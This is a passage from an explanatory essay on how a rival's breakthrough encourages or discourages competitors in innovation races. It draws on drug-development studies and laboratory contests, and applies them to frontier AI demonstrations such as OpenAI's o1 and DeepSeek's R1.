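Winning the race is then bad news. Suppose that each firm plans to invest today if it has found no flaw, and that a coin toss decides between them if both try. A firm that gets to invest should lower its estimate from 57 to 47 percent, because it was more likely to go first if its rival had quietly dropped out. Bobtcheff and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and it gives each firm a reason to wait longer before investing.

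They also find that a firm gains an advantage if others know that it is less likely to disclose its failures. If only one firm in the example publishes its failures, the secretive firm can be 73 percent confident when the other is silent, compared with 57 percent for the open firm, so the secretive firm is ready to invest sooner. Competitors therefore have a reason to hide their failures as well as their successes, even in a race where they would learn more if everyone published.

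## Checking the prediction against drug pipelines and laboratory contests

A laggard that presses on after a rival's success was not necessarily encouraged by it, because both firms may have been responding to the same scientific news. For example, when a university laboratory publishes the structure of a protein that causes a disease, the prospects of every company working on that disease improve. If one company then succeeds and another expands its programme soon afterwards, an observer who missed the publication would conclude that the first company's success encouraged the second.

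News that reaches all firms in a market can produce this pattern even if they ignore their rivals. Suppose that half of 100 markets receive good scientific news. With the news, leaders succeed in 40 percent of markets and laggards go ahead in 60 percent. Without it, leaders succeed in 10 percent and laggards go ahead in 20 percent. Within each half, the laggard's decision does not depend on the leader's result. Yet across all 100 markets, laggards go ahead in 52 percent of those where the leader succeeded and 36 percent of those where it did not.

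The same mistake can arise without any news. Two drugs that act on the same protein tend to work or fail together. A company whose own trial goes well will take its drug forward whether or not it has heard about its rival's trial, so its progress may reflect shared biology rather than anything it learned from the rival.

Researchers cannot assign breakthroughs to drug companies at random, but they can look for successes that rivals could not have foreseen, or compare rivals that stood to learn different amounts from the same success. They can also run laboratory contests, where the experimenter decides who learns what.

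### Rival projects at early and late stages

*Rival Signals and Project Selection* (Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos, 2023) examines what led the 15 largest pharmaceutical companies to move drugs from laboratory and animal tests into human trials between 1999 and 2016. It focuses on how that decision varied with the number of rival projects aimed at the same market.

A company is less likely to start human trials of its own drug when rivals have early-stage projects for the same market, and more likely to do so when rivals have late-stage ones.

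Markou and colleagues argue that every rival project is a sign of competition and also evidence that the problem may have a solution. An early-stage project is mainly a sign of competition, since most such projects fail and their existence proves little about feasibility. A project that has reached patients has survived several tests, so it is better evidence that the approach can work. This distinction is close to the one between the lost-prize effect and the feasibility signal.

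Common news alone does not easily explain the fall. A promising discovery should lead many firms to start early projects and also make the company more willing to advance its own, so the two should rise together. Common news can more easily explain the rise with late-stage rivals, because a discovery made ten years ago could have led to both the rival drugs now in clinical trials and a company project that is now ready to enter them.

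The age of the field could even explain both results. In a young field, most rival projects are at an early stage, and the company's own drug probably isn't ready for patients either. In an older field, more projects of every kind have matured. The counts could therefore have moved as they did without any firm learning from another.

The study also compares diseases with more and fewer potential patients, and drugs built on different technologies, to separate the two kinds of information. The number of patients should mainly affect how much competition matters, while the technology should mainly affect how much a rival's progress reveals. These comparisons make the age of the field less convincing as a simple explanation for the results, but the companies and their rivals still chose their own projects.

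The drugs that companies chose in response to rivals' progress were also more successful, but only once the rivals had resolved enough of the uncertainty. This counts against the idea that companies were merely following a fashion. Shared biology, rather than learning, could still explain the success, since a drug similar to several promising rival drugs would have better odds even if its owner had never heard of them.

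If the association with late-stage rivals does reflect encouragement, large drug companies presumably expect the market to have room for several drugs. In the two-stage race above, a leader that had nearly finished left the laggard with almost nothing. Companies that expected the same outcome would have little reason to follow rivals into human trials.

### When the regulator announces a breakthrough

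A count of rival projects changes slowly, and it is hard to say when a company noticed the change. The "breakthrough therapy" designations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has awarded since July 2012 are closer to dated events. They go to drugs for serious conditions when early clinical results show a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The FDA grants about 35 percent of applications. Designated drugs get close attention from the agency and are more likely than other drugs to reach the market, and to reach it sooner.

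Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, treat each designation as the moment when one firm becomes the leader and the others working on the same disease become laggards. They follow 12,038 projects that were in phase II, the first test of whether a drug works in patients, at some point between 2010 and 2021. A firm whose drug passes phase II has to decide whether to pay for phase III, which may involve thousands of patients. They measure how quickly rival projects move from phase II to phase III after a designation, compared with projects of the same age for related diseases where no rival has yet received one.

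On average, the designations had no detectable effect, but rivals' responses depended on how many projects had been competing before the designation. Rival projects became about 50 percent more likely to progress to phase III where there had been few competitors, and 23 percent less likely where there had been many.

Rival projects that acted on at least one of the same biological targets as the winning drug became more likely to progress in both kinds of market. In the crowded markets, projects that shared no target with the winner became about 35 percent less likely to progress, compared with 23 percent for all rivals together.

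Slowly accumulating scientific news probably doesn't explain these differences. In the five years before a designation, the projects it would later affect progressed at about the same rate as the comparison projects. That was also true when the winning firm had already announced a patent or completed a trial, which might have warned its rivals. The differences appeared only after the designation, within two years in the less crowded markets. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh get similar results when they leave out cancer drugs, which account for almost half of all designations.

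These checks can't rule out shared biology as an explanation. Suppose a designation reveals that blocking a certain protein helps patients. Another drug that blocks the same protein was already more likely to succeed in its own phase II trial. If that trial succeeds, the firm moves to phase III, and its project would progress faster than the comparison projects after the designation even if its managers had ignored the news. Projects that share a target should therefore progress faster whether or not firms respond to the feasibility signal.

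Garfinkel and Hammoudeh themselves explain the pattern mainly by distance to the technological frontier. They draw on a model by Aghion and colleagues in which a laggard invests to catch up if matching the leader would be profitable. It would be profitable in a market with little competition, but in a crowded market competition would remove most of the gain. Hashmi later extended the model to allow larger gaps between firms, and a laggard has more reason to invest when its gap is small. On this account, a project that shares the winner's technology progresses because it is close behind, and nobody needs to have changed their mind about feasibility.

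The break-even rule would produce much the same pattern for a different reason. A crowded market probably leaves less of the prize for a laggard, which makes a rival's success more discouraging. The market may also be crowded because firms already believed that the disease was treatable, in which case they learned less from the success. More competitors thus tend to mean a smaller surviving share and a higher prior belief, both of which discourage the laggard, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

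One of its smaller samples, drawn from markets where no firm yet had an approved drug when the designation came, is more suggestive. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh chose these markets because the competitors were probably close to level, as the model assumes. Firms in these markets also had the most reason to doubt that any drug would work. In the less crowded of these markets, the estimates imply that rival projects became about three times as likely to progress as comparison projects. A strong feasibility signal could explain this, but so could the absence of an established product to compete with.

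### What investors made of the news

Studying share prices partly avoids the shared-biology problem. A rival's announcement doesn't change a drug's biological prospects, so a sudden change in the share price of the drug's owner right afterward must come from what investors have learned or from how they expect firms to respond.

Garfinkel and Hammoudeh measured share price changes over the three trading days around each announcement. The winner's shares rose by 2.6 percent relative to those of firms outside the market, and rivals' shares fell by 0.1 percent. The fall was small partly because most rivals had many other projects. Still, investors usually saw a breakthrough as slightly bad news for competitors that were behind, so Mirati's 43 percent jump after Amgen's announcement was far from typical.

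Shares of rivals that had a technology in common with the winner did not fall detectably, unlike those of other rivals, and did 1.1 percentage points better. A comparison that includes firms outside the market implies a gap nearer 0.3 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if investors had learned that the shared technology worked. In discussing these firms' patents, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh offer one possible interpretation, that the firms hold a technology that "just received a credible outside signal of value."

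Other explanations remain. A firm with the right technology may become a more attractive takeover target, or investors may infer that the FDA will view similar drugs favorably. As Mirati's case showed, a higher share price also doesn't mean a firm has more reason to work.

Hepatitis C drugs show how hard it is to separate the effect of learning that a problem can be solved from the effect of learning how to solve it. Before 2013, most approved therapies used interferon, took six to twelve months and cured about 45 percent of patients. In 2013, Gilead's Harvoni, which cured more than 95 percent in twelve weeks, received a breakthrough designation. Firms then started over 30 new hepatitis C projects. More than half shared at least one target with Harvoni, and only one used interferon. These firms had clearly learned something from Gilead, but they could have learned which targets to aim at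 as well as that a much better drug was possible.

Another difficulty is that a firm can drop one project and start another without changing its total research spending, so a researcher who looked only at that total would miss both. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found no detectable change in rivals' total R&D spending after a designation. But the firms hit hardest, those with much of their portfolio in a crowded market, were more likely to start new projects, especially in less competitive markets. This fits the earlier point that the running cost of a race includes what the team could earn elsewhere.

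Rivals that already sold a drug for the disease became more likely to buy another firm or drug, and they ran down their cash and borrowed more, while rivals with nothing on the market bought less and saved. In the earlier example, an older product gave a laggard less reason to finish, because the new product would replace it. But if the leader's drug is going to replace the older product anyway, the laggard has sales to defend and little to lose by replacing its own product.

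### The mirror case of failure

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how firms with drugs in phase II responded when a competitor's project failed. When the failed project was for the same disease and used the same technology, firms abandoned their own at more than twice the usual rate. If weaker competition had mattered most, they would have become more reluctant to drop them. When the failed project used the same technology for a different disease, the rate rose by 18 percent. When it was for the same disease but used a different technology, the rate did not change on average, and it fell only in markets with little competition. So what firms learned about the technology affected their decisions more than the weaker competition did. Shared biology is a serious problem here too, since two similar drugs can fail separately for the same reason. Krieger therefore repeated the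 analysis on projects that were less likely to be failing independently, and concluded that coincidence did not drive the result. He also found that projects in the final stage of trials responded less to all such news, as expected if firms already had more evidence of their own. He estimated that firms that learned nothing from competitors would have run 3.7 percent more quarters of phase II trials, tying up more than two billion dollars. This is the clearest evidence in drug development that firms revise their beliefs in response to rivals' results, but it concerns only failures, so it does not show that firms speed up after a rival succeeds.

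### Copying a success in the laboratory

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter can rule out both common news and shared biology. In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested the contest rules that Halac and colleagues had analysed, with 56 participants at the University of Alaska Anchorage. Each attempt at an innovation was a draw from a bag of 20 poker chips, where green meant success and black meant failure.

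In Deck and Kimbrough's experiment, two contestants competed for a $40 prize by drawing chips from the same kind of bag. There was an 80 percent chance that the bag contained some green chips, which meant the innovation was feasible. Otherwise all the chips were black. Each contestant could draw up to twice and received $6 for declining a draw, which acted as the cost of research. Deck and Kimbrough varied the success rate, the share of green chips in a feasible bag, from 5 to 100 percent.

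The experimenters also varied two rules. The first contestant to succeed took the whole prize, or all successful contestants shared it. Contestants also either both learned the results of the first draws or each knew only their own. Participants wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation, and one randomly chosen task determined their pay. They earned $26.11 on average, plus $5 for arriving on time.

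The version with a shared prize and public results is closest to the laggard's problem. A contestant whose first draw failed learns whether the rival succeeded. A rival's success proves that the bag contains green chips but halves the prize. The table uses Deck and Kimbrough's formulas to show the average value of a second draw at that point, and their estimates to show how much more often contestants drew again after a rival's success than after two failures.

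| Success rate if feasible | Belief in feasibility after two failures | Average winnings from another draw after two failures | Average winnings after the rival's success | Difference in share of contestants drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | $1.53 | $1.00 | 0 points |
| 25% | 0.69 | $6.06 | $5.00 | +9 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | $7.50 | $10.00 | +16 points |
| 75% | 0.20 | $3.75 | $15.00 | +59 points |

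With a success rate of 75 percent, two failures are strong evidence against feasibility, and a second draw is worth less than the $6 a contestant gets for declining it. If the rival succeeds, the second draw is worth $15, and contestants responded strongly to that success. Deck and Kimbrough describe continuing after a rival's success as wasteful copying, since the organiser needs only one solution. But it is also direct evidence that people will continue when enough of the prize remains.

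Participants responded less to the lost prize. With a success rate of 25 percent, the rival's success lowers the value of another draw from just above $6 to $5, so a contestant who cared only about average winnings should have drawn after two failures and stopped after the success. Participants drew slightly more often after the success, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had only about a dollar at stake in that decision, so this is weak evidence that people neglect the lost-prize effect.

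The 59-point difference overstates how much a rival's success encourages contestants, because it compares news of success with news of failure. A laggard in a real race often hears either that a rival has succeeded or nothing at all. The private version of the shared contest allows a comparison between those two cases. At a success rate of 75 percent, Deck and Kimbrough's estimates imply that roughly 85 percent of contestants drew again when they knew nothing about their rival, about 40 percent when they knew that both had failed, and at least 94 percent when they knew that the rival had succeeded. Most of the difference therefore came from the discouraging effect of the rival's failure. News of success could raise the rate only a little, since nearly everyone continued without it.

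Task order might also have affected the comparison between the private and public versions. All participants met the contest rules in the same order, starting with private results and a shared prize, so experience with earlier tasks might have influenced later answers, although participants could go back and change their answers. Order is less of a concern for the 59-point difference, because both situations arose under the same rules.

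The theory predicted that the organiser would get the most research from a public winner-take-all contest when the success rate was 25 percent, and from a private shared contest when it was 75 percent. At 75 percent, the private shared contest did much better, with second draws 60 percentage points more common, but at 25 percent the two were about equal. The theory also predicted that when results were private and the winner took everything, contestants who failed would stop because their rival might already have won, but many drew again.

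Participants were generally keen to draw. With a success rate of 5 percent, a first draw was worth less than $2 on average, but 66 percent preferred it to a guaranteed $6. Some may have enjoyed the gamble or misjudged the odds. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how news changes people's decisions than to how much research they would do in a given contest.

### Learning that an opponent is ahead

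The contestants in Deck and Kimbrough's experiment had only one step to complete. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, tested a two-stage race much like Choi's. Only the first stage might be impossible. The first player to finish both stages won the prize, and the other got nothing.

The players had to solve puzzles instead of drawing chips. In each stage, they got a set of items with different weights and values, and a knapsack with a weight limit. They had to find a combination of items that fit in the knapsack and was worth at least a target amount. In an infeasible puzzle, no such combination existed, but a stuck player could not tell whether the puzzle was impossible or just hard. Players could quit at any time and take an alternative payment.

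The researchers told players that the chance of the first stage being impossible was zero, 20 percent or 40 percent. They also varied what players learned about their opponent. Under the Daylight rule, players learned immediately when the opponent completed the first stage. Under the Darkness rule, they learned nothing unless the opponent had won. Under the Silent Period rule, they learned the opponent's position only after a set time.

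When everyone knew that the first stage was possible, players tended to quit if they learned they were behind and to continue if they didn't know. This isolates the lost-prize effect, since players could not learn anything about feasibility from a rival's progress. When the first stage might be impossible, more players quit, but the increase came mostly under Darkness. Under Daylight, players still quit largely because they were behind. Mostagir and colleagues report "no evidence for the encouragement effect."

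This experiment is the most direct challenge to Choi's argument, but its design made encouragement hard to find. In the earlier two-stage example, a leader's success increased the laggard's return from staying only if the laggard's belief had fallen below about 0.52. The players in this experiment started with a belief of at least 0.6. In the two-stage example, two firms that started at 0.6 would reach 0.52 after four months without a success, and two that started at 0.8 would need about sixteen months. The figures would differ for puzzles, but even if the theory is correct, an opponent who finished quickly should have discouraged a player. A sharper test would look only at players who learned of an opponent's success after a long period without progress.

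Trailing players may also have learned something about their opponent. A player who solves a knapsack puzzle first is probably better at such puzzles, and the second stage was another knapsack puzzle. Trailing players could therefore have become certain that the first stage was possible and still have thought, with good reason, that they were unlikely to win. The experiment recorded whether they quit, which does not show what they believed.

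Earlier experiments in which the task was known to be feasible had mixed results. Mostagir and colleagues cite one in which high-school runners were more likely to give up a race if they could follow their opponent's performance throughout, and another in which people who were behind in a contest to add numbers kept going. Whether people quit when they see an opponent ahead probably depends on the task and on what they can earn by stopping.

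When the risk of impossibility was high but the first stage was in fact possible, players were more likely to complete it under the Silent Period rule than under either of the others. The rule helped to keep both players in the race. A player who expects useful news at a fixed time has a reason to keep working until then, and may succeed in the meantime. Players were also not discouraged by learning too early that they were behind.

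It did not generally help the players. Winners earned similar amounts per unit of time under all three rules. When someone won, the losers did best under Daylight, because they quit and took the alternative payment as soon as the opponent pulled ahead. A rule that keeps a laggard working can therefore hurt the laggard even if it helps whoever wants the problem solved.

### Predictions that still need a test of their own

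The evidence supports the two effects better than it supports the rule for weighing them. Krieger's results on failures suggest that competitors learn from each other about feasibility, and so do the share prices of firms with related technologies. The responses of firms in crowded drug markets and of trailing puzzle-solvers suggest that losing the prize can be the stronger effect. Deck and Kimbrough's contests show that a success can keep others working when half the prize remains.

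The central prediction, that the same success encourages a sceptical laggard and discourages a confident one, is still untested. Testing it would require varying the laggard's prior belief while holding the surviving share constant. Mostagir and colleagues varied the belief, but only between 0.6 and 1 and only in a contest where the loser got nothing. Deck and Kimbrough kept the initial chance of feasibility at 80 percent and changed the success rate, which affects both how informative a failure is and how much another attempt is worth. In the drug studies, crowding may change both the belief and the share.

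The drug studies also don't separate the news that a rival succeeded from knowledge of how it did so. Firms usually know which target a competitor's drug acts on, and its trial results may help them design their own. One useful comparison would be between rival projects whose mechanism an approved drug already uses and those whose mechanism nobody has yet proved. Both kinds of project should respond if laggards speed up because they are close behind the leader, but only the unproven ones should if laggards speed up because they have learned that the mechanism works.

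A laboratory contest could test the weighing rule more cheaply. Contestants would start with a belief of either 0.2 or 0.8 that the problem can be solved, and a rival's success would leave them either half the prize or none of it. They would hear that the rival had succeeded but not see the solution, and would state their belief before and after the news. If half the prize is left, the return on further work should rise for those who started at 0.2 and fall for those who started at 0.8. If none is left, both groups should stop, however certain they are that the problem can be solved.

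## Judging what a frontier AI demonstration does to rival developers

A capability demonstration publicly shows that an AI system can do something, whether or not its developer releases the system or explains how it works. Rival developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can act on a demonstration within months and seldom publish their plans, so outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether it encouraged them. Drug companies, by contrast, take years to act on a rival's success, and regulators record many of the steps.

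### What a demonstration can reveal

Every genuine demonstration is a feasibility signal because it shows that a result is possible. Many provide a second feasibility signal by showing that a general approach works. For example, a demonstration may show that a model gets better at mathematics when its developer rewards it for correct answers.

A developer may also disclose what the work cost. This changes a laggard's estimate of its running cost, c, but not its belief that the problem can be solved. For a small company, though, cost can determine feasibility, because it can't use an approach it can't afford.

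If the developer explains how it did the work or releases the model, laggards receive a method spillover. If the public can use the system, rivals can also collect its answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. This counts as spillover too, because a laggard can gain from a rival's outputs without learning anything new about what is possible.

The best-documented case for separating these kinds of information is OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, followed by DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

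### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

o1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, it solved 74 percent of the problems in that year's AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent. The public could not yet use the model with the 74 percent score. OpenAI released a weaker version, o1-preview, which solved about 45 percent.

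OpenAI also named its general approach, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Two charts showed o1's accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI spent more computing power on training and as the model spent more on each answer. A laggard deciding whether to invest heavily in the approach may have learned more from these charts than from the exam score, because there was no sign in them that the gains were about to stop. The charts used a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power, but OpenAI did not give the cost in dollars.

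OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not explain how the company chose the training problems or calculated the rewards. OpenAI also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw version, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. So o1 came close to a pure feasibility signal. Rivals learned that the result was possible and roughly what kind of training had produced it, but they did not get the training details or the outputs that would have helped them most.

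### What DeepSeek reports finding for itself

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained two reasoning models. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from its general language model, V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any human-written reasoning. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and simple rules checked whether each was correct and in the required format. Training favoured the answers that scored above their group's average. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It also began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of this.

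Guo and colleagues skipped the human examples because they suspected that imitation would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers added further rounds of training, using about 600,000 examples of reasoning that came mainly from one of their own earlier models. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75 percent and o1 solved 80 percent.

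DeepSeek's claim to an independent discovery concerns its method, because OpenAI had already said that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked. OpenAI had not said that checking final answers could be enough, or that a model could start without human-written reasoning.

| What became public | o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 74% on the 2024 AIME | 79.8% on the same exam |
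| General approach | Large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of reasoning | The same, even without human-written reasoning to start from |
| Cost | No dollar figure | $5.576 million for the final training run of V3, the underlying model |
| Method | Outline only | Training algorithm and reward rules, with more detail later |
| Outputs that others could train on | Answers and summaries | Full reasoning, and the model itself |

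Stratechery, a technology newsletter, explains that DeepSeek's cost figure comes from multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by $2 an hour, and that it covers only V3's final training run. Press reports often gave it as the cost of R1. A lagging developer that based its own budget on the figure would have allowed for one successful run and nothing else.

The recipe was also incomplete at first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1* quotes a reader who found almost nothing in the paper about the reinforcement learning environments, the problems and automatic checks used to train the model. An expanded version of the paper lists them by type, including 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming problems.

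### Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI and President Trump's chief AI adviser suggested that DeepSeek had copied from ChatGPT. Neither had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025).

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. They say it was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They deny deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of that training. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check it without the training data.

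If the allegation were true, R1 would be due more to spillover and less to DeepSeek's own research, but the allegation would still not fully explain R1. OpenAI's answers had been spreading across the web since long before o1, so they do not explain why a strong reasoning model appeared four months after o1. Users of o1 also saw only summaries of its reasoning, which are a poor substitute for the long worked solutions that R1 learned to write.

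### Whether o1 changed DeepSeek's plans

DeepSeek was already working in this direction. The algorithm that compares answers within a group comes from DeepSeek's February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, Willison quotes the December 2024 V3 paper's description of how DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from its R1 series into V3. So DeepSeek had working reasoning models within about three and a half months of OpenAI's announcement.

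o1 may still have influenced DeepSeek. DeepSeek might have been exploring the idea on a small scale and committed serious computing power to it only after seeing OpenAI's charts. It might equally have been on course to train R1 anyway. The published dates fit both accounts. Deciding between them would require records of when DeepSeek enlarged the project and what its managers believed at the time.

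We can still estimate how much o1 should have raised the confidence of a developer in this position. Suppose the developer had seen a 50 percent chance that the general approach would work at scale, and a 60 percent chance that its own base model and engineers were good enough to use it. As in the earlier drug example, the rival's success settles only the shared question of whether the general approach works, so the developer's overall chance rises from 30 to 60 percent. The break-even share is 0.5, the probability the developer had given the general approach before o1. For a developer that had given it only a 20 percent chance, the break-even share would be 0.2.

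Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in December 2024 that it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works, according to an article on techyes. His remark describes the laggard's advantage, but he made it at about the time of the V3 paper, a month before R1, so he was not commenting on R1. He also did not distinguish the feasibility signal from the method spillover, although o1 gave rivals much more of the signal than of the method. And as the head of a leading company, he has an interest in describing his rivals' work as copying.

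### How much of the prize remained

The earlier calculation for a product that sells for ten years also works for a demonstration like o1. If the follower arrives L months after the leader, the capability earns a steady income for T months before something better replaces it, and the follower wins a fraction m of the market from its arrival, then the surviving share is

s = m(1 − L/T).

With a lag of four months, an 18-month commercial life and an equal split, s is about 0.39. At that value, the demonstration would encourage the developer that had given the approach a 20 percent chance of working and discourage the one that had given it 50 percent.

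The lag between o1 and R1 depends on the starting date. R1 matched o1's headline exam score four months after OpenAI announced it, but the version of o1 that Guo and colleagues compare with R1 dates from 17 December 2024, about a month before R1 appeared. The lag should run from the announcement when judging feasibility, because that is when rivals learned that the result was possible, and from the release when judging the prize, because that is when the leader could start to earn money from it. Neither date shows how long OpenAI had had the capability before announcing it.

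R1 was also an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so the four months are also the open-weight lag for this capability, the time before a freely available model matched what the leader had shown. Exam scores probably make that lag look shorter than it was. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported an early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1, though well ahead of everyone else's models at reasoning on many tasks. By then OpenAI had also unveiled o1's successor, o3, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model that was no longer OpenAI's most advanced.

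The open-weight lag matters most to a third developer that hopes to sell a similar model. If a free alternative arrives at the same time and cuts prices by three-quarters, that developer's share in the example falls from 0.39 to about 0.10. R1's release therefore gave such developers their strongest encouragement and most useful method yet, but also removed much of what they could charge for using that method.

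The most direct evidence of m is the revenue followers earn after catching up, not the leader's total revenue. For R1, the early evidence is about users instead. About a week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the American app stores for both iPhones and Android phones, with ChatGPT second, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers. Users evidently found it easy to try a new supplier, which suggests that the leader's head start had not locked them in. But the app is free, so downloads do not measure revenue, and someone who tries it can keep paying for another chatbot.

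Frequent changes of leader shorten T, so a follower has less left to earn from any one capability. But they also show that being behind is temporary, which makes staying in the race for the next capability more valuable. If the prize is ten years of income from the whole market rather than 18 months of income from one model, a four-month delay costs almost nothing, and an equal split leaves a surviving share of 0.48.

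Much of the disagreement about whether rivals' successes deter AI developers may come from this choice of prize. A company that sells a single product should use the shorter horizon. A company trying to build ever more general systems will treat most demonstrations as intermediate successes and ask mainly whether it can catch up before anyone reaches the final goal.

### A gap too short for a response

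In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. According to reports in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack. The order of these results alone does not show that Anthropic's success influenced OpenAI's work.

The timing makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was developed in response to the Mythos Preview result. According to figures quoted by Stratechery, DeepSeek's initial training of V3 took nearly two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and the company had already designed the model by then. A developer that first learned in April that the attack was possible would have had to change its plans, train a model, test it and give the evaluators access, all within weeks. GPT-5.5 must have been largely complete when the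 Mythos Preview result became known.

A short gap between two developers' results can be strong evidence that they worked in parallel. In an invented example, suppose that two developers working independently reach the same result six months apart on average, with the gap following the same kind of random process as the successes in earlier examples. They then have a 15 percent chance of finishing within a month of each other. If a developer that starts only after its rival's demonstration has a 1 percent chance of finishing within a month, a gap of a month or less is about fifteen times as likely under parallel work as under a response.

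The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is much less informative. On the same assumptions, parallel developers finish within four months of each other 49 percent of the time. If a developer responding to the demonstration has a 25 percent chance of finishing that soon, a gap this short is only about twice as likely with parallel work as with a response to the demonstration.

The developers may still have learned from each other while working in parallel. Both may have drawn encouragement from earlier models that completed part of the attack, or from years of published results showing that larger models do better. In that case, they had the feasibility signal long before April, and the first complete run added little to it.

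However, a month is long enough for a company to change when it releases a finished model or which of the model's abilities it advertises. An observer who counts releases may mistake such decisions for faster research.

### What would count as a response

By Sam Altman's account, DeepSeek's R1 changed OpenAI's release schedule but not its research. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes a post of 28 January 2025 in which Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and promised to "pull up some releases". BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. In the same statement, Altman said that OpenAI would continue with its research roadmap and that computing power was more important than ever.

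Meta's response looks more like spillover. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors the company was still digesting several novel things DeepSeek had done and hoped to implement some of them. Meta already knew from o1 that strong reasoning models were possible, and R1 added a set of techniques.

A departure from the company's earlier trend in hiring, computing power or research direction would be better evidence of encouragement. Suppose a developer has been raising the share of its computing power spent on reinforcement learning by one percentage point a quarter, and the share is 5 percent when a rival demonstrates the approach. Two quarters later the share is 12 percent, 5 points above the 7 percent expected from the trend. Over the same period, a second developer, which was already committed to the approach and had little to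 learn from the demonstration, has risen 2 points above its own trend, perhaps because chips became cheaper. The demonstration could then explain about 3 of the first developer's 5 extra points.

Each measure has a weakness. Companies order chips and data centres long in advance, so total spending reveals little about their response to a recent demonstration. How a company divides its existing computing power between projects is more informative. Job advertisements are dated and describe the work, but a person hired from the leader may bring the method along, which would again make it hard to separate the signal's effect from spillover. A cancelled project is useful evidence if the company dropped an approach that the demonstration had made look inferior, but outsiders seldom learn of cancellations, and companies may give other reasons for them.

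The months between o1 and R1 make it unusually easy to separate the effect of a feasibility signal from the effect of a published method. From 12 September 2024 until DeepSeek published R1, developers outside OpenAI knew that the approach worked but had no detailed public account of how to make it work on this scale. A company that started a large reasoning project in those months was probably responding to the feasibility signal, unless it had already planned the project or had hired people who knew the method. A company that waited until February 2025 could have been responding to the signal or to DeepSeek's publication. Internal budgets from that period would show whether more companies started before or after DeepSeek published.

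### Records under open and closed competition

Even a burst of progress after a breakthrough does not prove that the breakthrough encouraged anyone. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI benchmarks. In every field, new records came in clusters with long gaps between them. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

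Yin and Wang explain the clusters with a model that doesn't include beliefs. A solution has many components, each with a score. Some attempts are radical and replace every component at random. Others are incremental. They keep the best existing solution and try new versions of one component until it improves, then move on to the next. Each improvement opens a fresh component to work on, so one record tends to lead quickly to more. In AI, a new training approach might count as radical, and the adjustments that follow it as incremental. An observer should therefore expect some burst of records after any advance that others can build on, and should attribute only records beyond that burst to encouragement.

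The model also predicts faster progress when everyone can see the best solution. Yin and Wang tested this on a series of programming contests. In the early contests, all entries were public from the start, while later contests hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length, and within the later contests the pace picked up when the entries became public. The second comparison is more persuasive because the contestants and the problem stayed the same.

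These figures count records, not the size of each improvement. When entries are public, contestants can set many records by making tiny changes to each other's work, so 2.3 times as many records need not mean that the best solution improved 2.3 times as fast.

Yin and Wang compared the current record holder with everyone else in closed data-science contests. Record holders kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for the others fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. In the model, the record holder's rate falls by about 9 percent between the thousandth and two-thousandth attempts, while everyone else's falls by half.

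Such contests usually publish scores as they go along. If these did, the other contestants knew that a better score was achievable but not how to achieve it, like OpenAI's rivals after o1. The falling rate at which they set records would then suggest that a feasibility signal without the method does little to help laggards overtake a leader. Another explanation is that record holders are probably better at the task. Counting records also misses any laggard that works harder and closes most of the gap without setting one.

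Yin and Wang argue that their results extend to frontier AI, but they have not tested this. They expect developers who release their code or models to support faster progress, and leaders who keep their best systems private to pull away from rivals who can't see them. R1 counts against the second prediction, since DeepSeek nearly matched a closed system within months. But DeepSeek had an outline of the approach and was trying to match a known result, not beat an unseen one. Contest entries are also easy to copy and modify, whereas a developer that has read the R1 paper still needs a strong base model and a lot of computing power.

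### Who still has something to learn

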